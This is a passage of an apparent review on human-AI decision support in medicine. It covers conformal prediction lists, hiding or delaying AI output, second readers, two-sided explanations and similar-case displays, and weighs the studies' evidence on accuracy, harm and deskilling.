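Participants did not value the lists more than the other displays. When asked what they would pay for the same help in another round, they offered an average of $1.78 for conformal lists and $1.70 for the top answer. People who used the lists had earned about $0.98 more than people without AI.

### Requiring people to choose from the list

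An expert who is allowed to choose an answer outside the list has to judge when to trust the list, and people are often bad at that. Straitouri and colleagues therefore propose a system in which the expert must pick from the list. She is certain to be wrong if the right answer is missing, but otherwise she has fewer wrong answers to choose from.

They use the mistakes experts make without a list to estimate how much a list would help. Suppose an expert shown a picture of a truck says "truck" 70% of the time, "car" 20%, "aeroplane" 1% and something else 9%. If the list contains only truck, car and aeroplane, and she still chooses among these three in the same proportions, she will be right 70/91, or 77%, of the time.

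The developer then chooses the coverage that makes the expert most accurate, which needn't be 90% or 95%. In this invented example, the expert working alone gets 760 of 1,000 cases right.

| Coverage | Right answers lost because the list excludes them | Right answers gained from having fewer options | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 60 | 816 |
| 95% | 20 | 130 | 870 |
| 85% | 80 | 150 | 830 |

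The developer can promise that the system won't make experts worse because lists that exclude almost nothing are always an option. With such lists, an expert does about as well as she would alone, so the best setting can't be much worse than that. But the developer has to find the best setting from limited data. With 1,200 cases for estimating the expert's accuracy, the chosen setting is proven, with 95% confidence, to be at most 13 percentage points below the best one. In simulations, the gap was much smaller.

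The estimate also assumes that removing some options doesn't change how the expert chooses among the rest. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that people violate this assumption in many experiments. Their simulated experts still did better with the lists when the researchers built in strong violations. On everyday images in ten categories, simulated experts modelled on real people's mistakes were 94.7% accurate alone and about 99% accurate with the lists, but no real person used the system.

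*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then tested short lists of possible answers with 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The strict version required participants to choose from the list, while the lenient version also let them select "Other" and then any category. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting.

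The proposed explanation is that people rarely made good use of the freedom to answer outside the list. In the lenient version, they gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one more often than they found the right answer when the list omitted it. This is suggestive, but the wrong answers include wrong choices from the list, which people could also make in the strict version.

This study replaces the earlier model of the expert with a weaker assumption called monotonicity. Under this assumption, someone who finds the right answer on a long list would also have found it on any shorter list that contained it. A program can then learn the best setting quickly, because a right answer on a list of six also counts for the shorter lists that contain it. Nobody can check the assumption for an individual, because a person can see a picture for the first time only once. On average, though,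 people did better with shorter lists unless the pictures were very easy.

The strict version prevents the expert from correcting the classifier when the right answer is not on its list. A participant labelling a photograph has little information that the classifier lacks, but Anna's gynaecologist may have a biopsy result that points to a diagnosis the list omits. Straitouri and colleagues accept that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act would probably require this for a high-risk system.

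A list that raises average accuracy can still harm particular people. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harmed if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. Under monotonicity, this happens only when the list excludes a right answer the expert would have chosen alone, so a developer can use experts' unaided decisions to estimate how often it happens and then cap the rate. In the table, a hospital that allowed harm in at most 1% of cases would have to choose 99% coverage and accept 816 right answers instead of 870. The paper's data from two studies with real people show the same kind of trade-off between accuracy and harm.

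### What should someone do with a list?

Hullman and colleagues object that the best use of a list is undefined, because the list doesn't show how likely each item is. Suppose a list built for 99% coverage contains "benign" and "early-stage cancer". The chance of cancer might be 3% or 60%. With the harms used earlier for ovarian surgery, operating is better on average only if that chance is above about 6%, so the gynaecologist can't tell from the list whether to operate.

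A reader could assign probabilities to the answers on a list in several ways. Hullman and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, which normally occur in 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of cases. The list, built for 95% coverage, contains B and C. One reader might split the 95% between B and C in their usual proportions, giving B 63% and C 32% and leaving 5% for A. Another might ignore A and treat B and C as equally likely. The correct probabilities depend on how often each answer is right when this particular list appears, which readers can't work out from the coverage.

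Kiyani and colleagues offer one reply, which Hullman and colleagues describe. Suppose a cautious decision-maker knows only the coverage, which is how often the list contains the true answer, and wants the lowest limit on harm that she can count on that often. Her best rule is to pick the action whose worst outcome, across the answers on the list, is least bad. If the list is "benign, early-stage cancer", the worst outcome has a harm of 15 if she operates and 95 if she waits, so she operates.

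This answers the objection for someone who wants that kind of protection, but it can increase the average harm. If the chance of cancer is 3%, operating has an expected harm of 5.3, compared with 2.9 for waiting. The rule can also lead to waiting when operating would do less harm. The woman whose list contains only "benign" has an 8% chance of cancer if her scores are calibrated. Under the rule, the gynaecologist waits, with an expected harm of 7.6, although operating would have an expected harm of 5.8. A hospital with well-calibrated scores therefore loses useful information by showing only the list.

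Theorists are working on other rules. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) looks for the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case the coverage permits, and for the lists that make this rule work best. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers decisions that affect the outcome, such as whether to operate or wait, where each option would need its own list of possible results. It examines which guarantee would justify choosing the action with the least bad outcome on its list.

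A more practical reply is that people don't use probabilities ideally either. Hullman and colleagues accept that a list can draw a busy doctor's attention to possibilities she would not have considered, and save her from thinking through hundreds of others. They cite interviews in which clinicians described using lists to rule out a condition that would make a treatment dangerous, or to pick out patients who should stay in hospital. Guarantees are also easier to provide for lists than for probabilities, because fully calibrating the probabilities for many categories can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of categories.

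Designers can combine a short list with scores by showing a score beside each answer. Dermatologists in Tschandl's study did well with scores for all seven diagnoses, and a list could keep such a display short when there are hundreds of categories.

### Who benefits from lists?

Lists helped least where the classifier was weakest. In Cresswell and colleagues' object task, the classifier's accuracy varied much more between categories than people's did. It recognized bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones poorly, and people with conformal lists tended to do worse on these than people with no help. For some objects that the classifier recognized well, such as backpacks and sandals, people with lists did better than either people or the classifier alone. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and results for objects may not apply to patients. But if the same pattern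 held for diseases, the lists would harm patients whose diseases the classifier recognized worst.

Giving every group the same coverage may not solve this. A classifier has to produce longer lists for groups that are harder to classify, and people do worse with longer lists. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme readers, an expert who finds the right answer whenever it is on the list and a guesser who picks an item from it at random. Suppose raising coverage for a rare tumour from 80% to 95% lengthens the lists from two items to four. The expert's accuracy would rise from 80% to 95%, but the guesser's would fall from 40% to 24%.

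In its simulations, one method of building lists raised accuracy for the worst-served categories and lowered it only slightly for the best-served ones. Hullman and colleagues also cite a follow-up by Cresswell and other researchers, *Conformal prediction sets can cause disparate impact*. Real doctors fall somewhere between the expert and the guesser, so a hospital would need to measure, for each group, the lists' coverage and the accuracy of doctors' decisions with and without the lists.

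## Does it help to delay the output, or to show evidence in place of an answer?

A hospital can keep the same classifier but change when, or whether, its staff see the output. With immediate output, Anna's gynaecologist sees the 70% when she opens the file. With delayed output, she records her own diagnosis before seeing the score, and may then change her diagnosis. Cabitza and Natali call this an adjunct system. With hidden output, she never sees the score. A program compares her diagnosis with the classifier's, and if they differ, a second gynaecologist makes the final diagnosis.

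### Four medical studies

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements using real past cases. Radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans, medical professionals classified ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on x-rays, and specialists and trainees judged short endoscopy videos of the digestive tract.

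| | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 14 | 44 | 16 | 256 |
| Cases | 240 | 20 | 18 | 90 |
| Accuracy of one person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Immediate output | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Delayed output | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Hidden output, second reader | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Hidden output did best in three studies, but two of them didn't test immediate output. The third, the MRI study, compared all three arrangements, but the radiologists saw immediate output on one half of the scans and delayed output on the other, and one half may have been harder.

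The researchers simulated hidden output rather than having readers work with it. They picked one reader's unaided answer at random and compared it with the AI's. If the two differed, they used another random reader's unaided answer to the same case. They report margins of error of about one percentage point or less, but calculated them from the number of simulation runs, which they could increase without adding readers or cases. With only 18 x-rays, each image accounts for more than 5 points of accuracy, so the difference between 88% and 89% is too small to be meaningful.

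The endoscopy paper gives the AI's accuracy as 80%, 82% and 84% in different places, so the advantage of hidden output over the AI alone could be anywhere from 1 to 5 percentage points.

The ECG study's results are the hardest to explain. People were right 54% of the time alone and the AI 70%, so if their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right about 86% of the time. To reach 82%, the group that didn't record an answer first would have had to know almost every time whether to believe themselves or the AI. The group that did record an answer first was much worse at this and reached only 66%. The researchers assigned the groups at random, but the 54% comes only from the group that answered first, and the other group may have been better at reading ECGs to begin with.

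### How much does the second reader contribute?

With hidden output, the second reader's answer settles every disagreement, so the gain over a single reader might have little to do with AI. Arithmetic can separate the two contributions. Suppose readers are right about 76% of MRI scans, the AI is right about 80%, and all their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 scans:

- The first reader and the AI agree on 656, and are right about 608 of them.
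- They disagree on the other 344, and the first reader is right about 152 of those.
- The second reader is right about 76% of the 344, or 261.

The total is 608 + 261 = 869, or 87%, which matches the simulated result. The first reader alone would have got 760 right. If the hospital instead picked 344 scans at random and replaced the first reader's answers with the second reader's, accuracy would stay at 76%, since the second reader is no better than the first. The second reader improves accuracy only because the classifier sends her scans on which the first reader did unusually badly.

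Another person could do that job almost as well as the classifier. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compare hidden output with a vote among people, in which two read each case and a third breaks ties. If H is the chance that a person is right and A the chance that the AI is right, the accuracy is

hidden output: HA + [H(1 − A) + (1 − H)A] × H

human vote: H² + 2H²(1 − H)

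For the MRI figures, the human vote reaches 85.5% accuracy. People could therefore achieve more than 9 of the 11 points gained by hidden output without any AI, but they would need an average of 2.4 readings per scan, compared with 1.3 for hidden output. In the x-ray study, where the AI was about as accurate as an orthopaedist, the formulas give nearly the same accuracy for both methods, so the AI would only save labour.

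A better classifier contributes more. Berger and colleagues applied both methods to six existing datasets on skin cancer, faked videos, political forecasts and rearrests. The hidden-output method was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the human vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human readings. The classifier alone was even more accurate on all six datasets, so accuracy gave no reason to involve people. The researchers justify including them for accountability, for legal reasons, and because AI systems sometimes fail unexpectedly.

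The formulas assume that people make independent mistakes, which is often untrue because some cases are hard for everyone. In endoscopy, the formulas predict 88% for hidden output, and the simulation gave 85%. They also assume that the second reader has the same information as the first. This is true for an x-ray, but a colleague who reads Anna's file hasn't examined her or heard how her symptoms began. If the program replaces the gynaecologist's answer with the colleague's, it may discard the better-informed judgement.

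Hiding the output also doesn't help with mistakes that the first reader and the classifier both make. In the MRI example, they agree on a wrong answer for 48 of the 1,000 scans, and no second reader sees those scans.

### Why a fresh reader can do better than a second thought

Delayed output and hidden output both give a disputed case another look. With delayed output, the first reader looks again, knowing that the AI disagrees, while with hidden output a second reader looks without knowing the first reader's answer or that the AI disagrees. In the formula for hidden output, the last H is the chance that the second reader is right. Cabitza and colleagues use the same formula for delayed output, but replace that H with R, a measure of how well people judge when to accept the AI's answer. Hidden output is better whenever H is larger than R. In the MRI study, H was 76% and R was 27%.

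The paper's formulas correctly predicted the best arrangement in all four studies, but their accuracy estimates for delayed output were poor. With the paper's values, the formula gives 77% accuracy for x-rays, where the orthopaedists reached 88%, and 78% for ECGs, where people reached 66%. A hospital would do better to test delayed output than to calculate its likely accuracy.

Larger datasets support the main idea. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with about 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, including dermatologists, doctors performing colonoscopies and online workers. In all ten, hiding the AI's output gave more accurate results than showing it to people as advice, by 4.45 points overall. The next table shows what happened when a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

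| | Advice shown to the same person | Second person, advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer agrees with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejects the AI's | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. Because the second person had no first answer to keep, she agreed with a correct AI twice as often. She also made the same mistake as the AI more often, because cases that mislead a classifier tend to mislead people too.

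Hidden output therefore raised accuracy by 10.4 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points where the AI was wrong. If these effects hold elsewhere, hidden output helps overall when the AI's accuracy, p, is above about 53%, because 10.4p is then greater than 11.9(1 − p). The AI was right 77% of the time in these datasets. But people must also be competent at the task. Hidden output did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time.

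The results depend heavily on the second reader's accuracy. For the least accurate third of first readers, hiding the output and using a second reader from the most accurate third was 17 points better than showing them the output. With a second reader from the least accurate third, it was 1 point worse. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for the disputed cases, which made up between a fifth and a half of all cases.

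These figures also come from people who answered alone. In practice, a second reader might learn that she is called only when the first reader disagrees with the AI, and start guessing which of them was wrong. Earlier evidence on abstention gives some reason to worry about this, since knowing that a model had withheld an answer sometimes changed clinicians' decisions. The first reader may never find out that anyone disagreed with her, and so lose a chance to learn from the case.

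### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are obstacles meant to make people think before they accept an answer. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These three groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

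Later results suggest why the obstacle can also do harm. In an exploratory analysis of their visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues looked at 206 cases in which 27 people had given an answer that differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. For example, if the least confident people adopted it 80% of the time, the most confident would do so 31% of the time. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so more confident people were harder to persuade even when they were wrong and the AI was right.

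Delay is also risky when a decision is urgent. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied decisions in medical emergencies, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, in which a recommendation appeared partway through a countdown. In one set of 70 decisions where the recommendation was wrong, participants had already answered 58 times when it appeared, and they switched to a wrong answer only twice. Answering early protected them from bad advice, but good advice may also come too late to help if a doctor has already begun to act.

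Delaying the output gave mixed results in the four medical studies. Radiologists reading MRI scans were about as accurate with delayed output as they were alone, and less accurate than the AI. Orthopaedists reading x-rays gained 9 points. Delay is therefore not a reliable way to get the benefit of advice without over-reliance, even if it is sensible for doctors to form their own view first.

### Arguments for both answers

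Some researchers have kept the pause for thought but changed what people see afterwards. They worry that an answer with a convincing explanation can be more misleading than an answer alone. In experiments reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when it explained its answer, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Accuracy barely changed, and the most persuasive explanations slowed people down considerably. Expertise may offer some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

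One response is to present evidence for every option and recommend none. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, call this "Judicial AI", because the doctor hears both sides and then rules. They recruited eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists to look for fractures on 18 spinal x-rays chosen for their difficulty. Each doctor first recorded a diagnosis and her confidence in it, then saw two activation maps, which are copies of the x-ray with some areas highlighted. One map highlighted evidence for a fracture, and the other highlighted evidence against one. The doctor could then revise her diagnosis.

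*How to Explain in XAI* (Fregosi, 2025), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that the doctors were at least as accurate after seeing the maps as before. Among experienced doctors, accuracy rose by 0.99 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.47), but the reported p-value of .045 is much weaker evidence than such an interval would normally imply. The original paper ties this improvement to complex cases, while the summary does not. Less experienced doctors became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate. The researchers suspect that weighing two opposing explanations overloaded them, but didn't measure this.

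This pattern is troubling in a safety measure, since less experienced doctors probably need the most help. It also conflicts with the hope that two-sided arguments would teach people to reason about a case. A novice who can't tell a fracture from a shadow may be unable to choose between two highlighted images that were each made to look convincing.

The study can't show that two arguments are better than one answer, because no participant was given just one recommendation. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the x-ray twice. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) describe a follow-up that makes this comparison in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with one recommendation and five with two competing diagnoses, which come from either one system or two. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the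 follow-up. Everyone gets the single recommendations first, so practice could make the competing diagnoses look more helpful than they are.

Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses, and the competing recommendations to make doctors feel more strongly that the decision is theirs. If she is right, hospitals will have to decide how many more errors they would accept to preserve that feeling.

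### Similar cases from the past

A system can also show what happened to other patients. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), ten specialist orthopaedists and six residents (doctors in specialist training) looked for fractures on 18 spinal x-rays. After each first diagnosis, a program showed the doctor three similar x-rays with known outcomes. Two matched the doctor's diagnosis and one had the opposite outcome. The program gave no answer or score for the new patient.

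Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could easily be due to chance (p = .53). Across 288 diagnoses, doctors corrected 11 mistakes and introduced 5, a net reduction of about one mistake per 48 diagnoses.

Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, but none of the residents did, even though the residents rated the similar cases as more useful. The residents were more accurate to begin with (83% compared with 76%), so they had less room to improve. The difference may mean little with so few people, but it is another reason not to judge a tool by how much its users like it.

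The doctors' confidence rose more often than it fell. Cabitza and colleagues count this as a benefit, but that is doubtful when accuracy hardly changed. The display may even have encouraged unearned confidence, because two of the three examples always had the diagnosis the doctor had just given. Similar images can also mislead in other ways. One x-ray showed a hard-to-see fracture, but the most similar past images were of patients without a fracture.

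In the x-ray study in *Five Degrees of Separation*, 16 orthopaedists also diagnosed 18 spinal x-rays, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 79% to 88%, a gain of 9 points compared with 2 in the other study. The comparison is rough, because the studies weren't designed to be compared and their orthopaedists or x-rays may have differed. But the result is consistent with what Tschandl and colleagues found for skin lesions, where seeing the network's probabilities for each diagnosis improved accuracy and seeing similar photographs did not.

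### Time, satisfaction and skill

For 1,000 MRI scans, immediate output requires staff to make 1,000 decisions. Delayed output requires 2,000, though the second look is usually short when the AI agrees. Hidden output would require about 1,320 readings, because the first reader and the AI disagreed on 32% of scans in the MRI study, and each disagreement needs a second reader. A clinic with only one gynaecologist therefore can't use hidden output. A breast screening programme where two radiologists already read every image could save work by replacing one of them with the classifier and calling her in only for disagreements. But it would lose her independent check on images where the first radiologist and the classifier are both wrong.

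Satisfaction is harder to compare because the studies asked different questions of different people. The "judicial" display got a positive rating for usefulness 57% of the time, and ratings of the similar cases averaged 2.7 out of 4. Neither study asked doctors to rate an ordinary recommendation, so these ratings can't show which format doctors prefer.

Claims about the effect on skill are mostly predictions. Advocates of delayed and hidden output often argue that doctors who see an answer with every case will gradually lose the ability to manage without one. *Never tell me the odds* calls this a conjecture that still needs strong evidence, but argues for acting on it as a precaution. *Five Degrees of Separation* rates each arrangement for its risk of "deskilling", but the ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Where two arrangements are about equally accurate, as in the x-ray study,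 the paper relies on these ratings to recommend delayed output for its lower risk to skills. Berger and colleagues expect hidden output to protect skills, since nobody's first judgement depends on the AI. None of these studies tested doctors again after months of use.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a later study by Buçinca and colleagues, did measure skill, though over a much shorter time. It compared two kinds of explanation with 628 participants. One-sided explanations gave reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive explanations gave reasons why that choice was better than the answer a person would probably have given. People who received contrastive explanations became better at deciding on their own, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. They still received a recommendation, so it may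 be possible to protect skills without hiding the answer.
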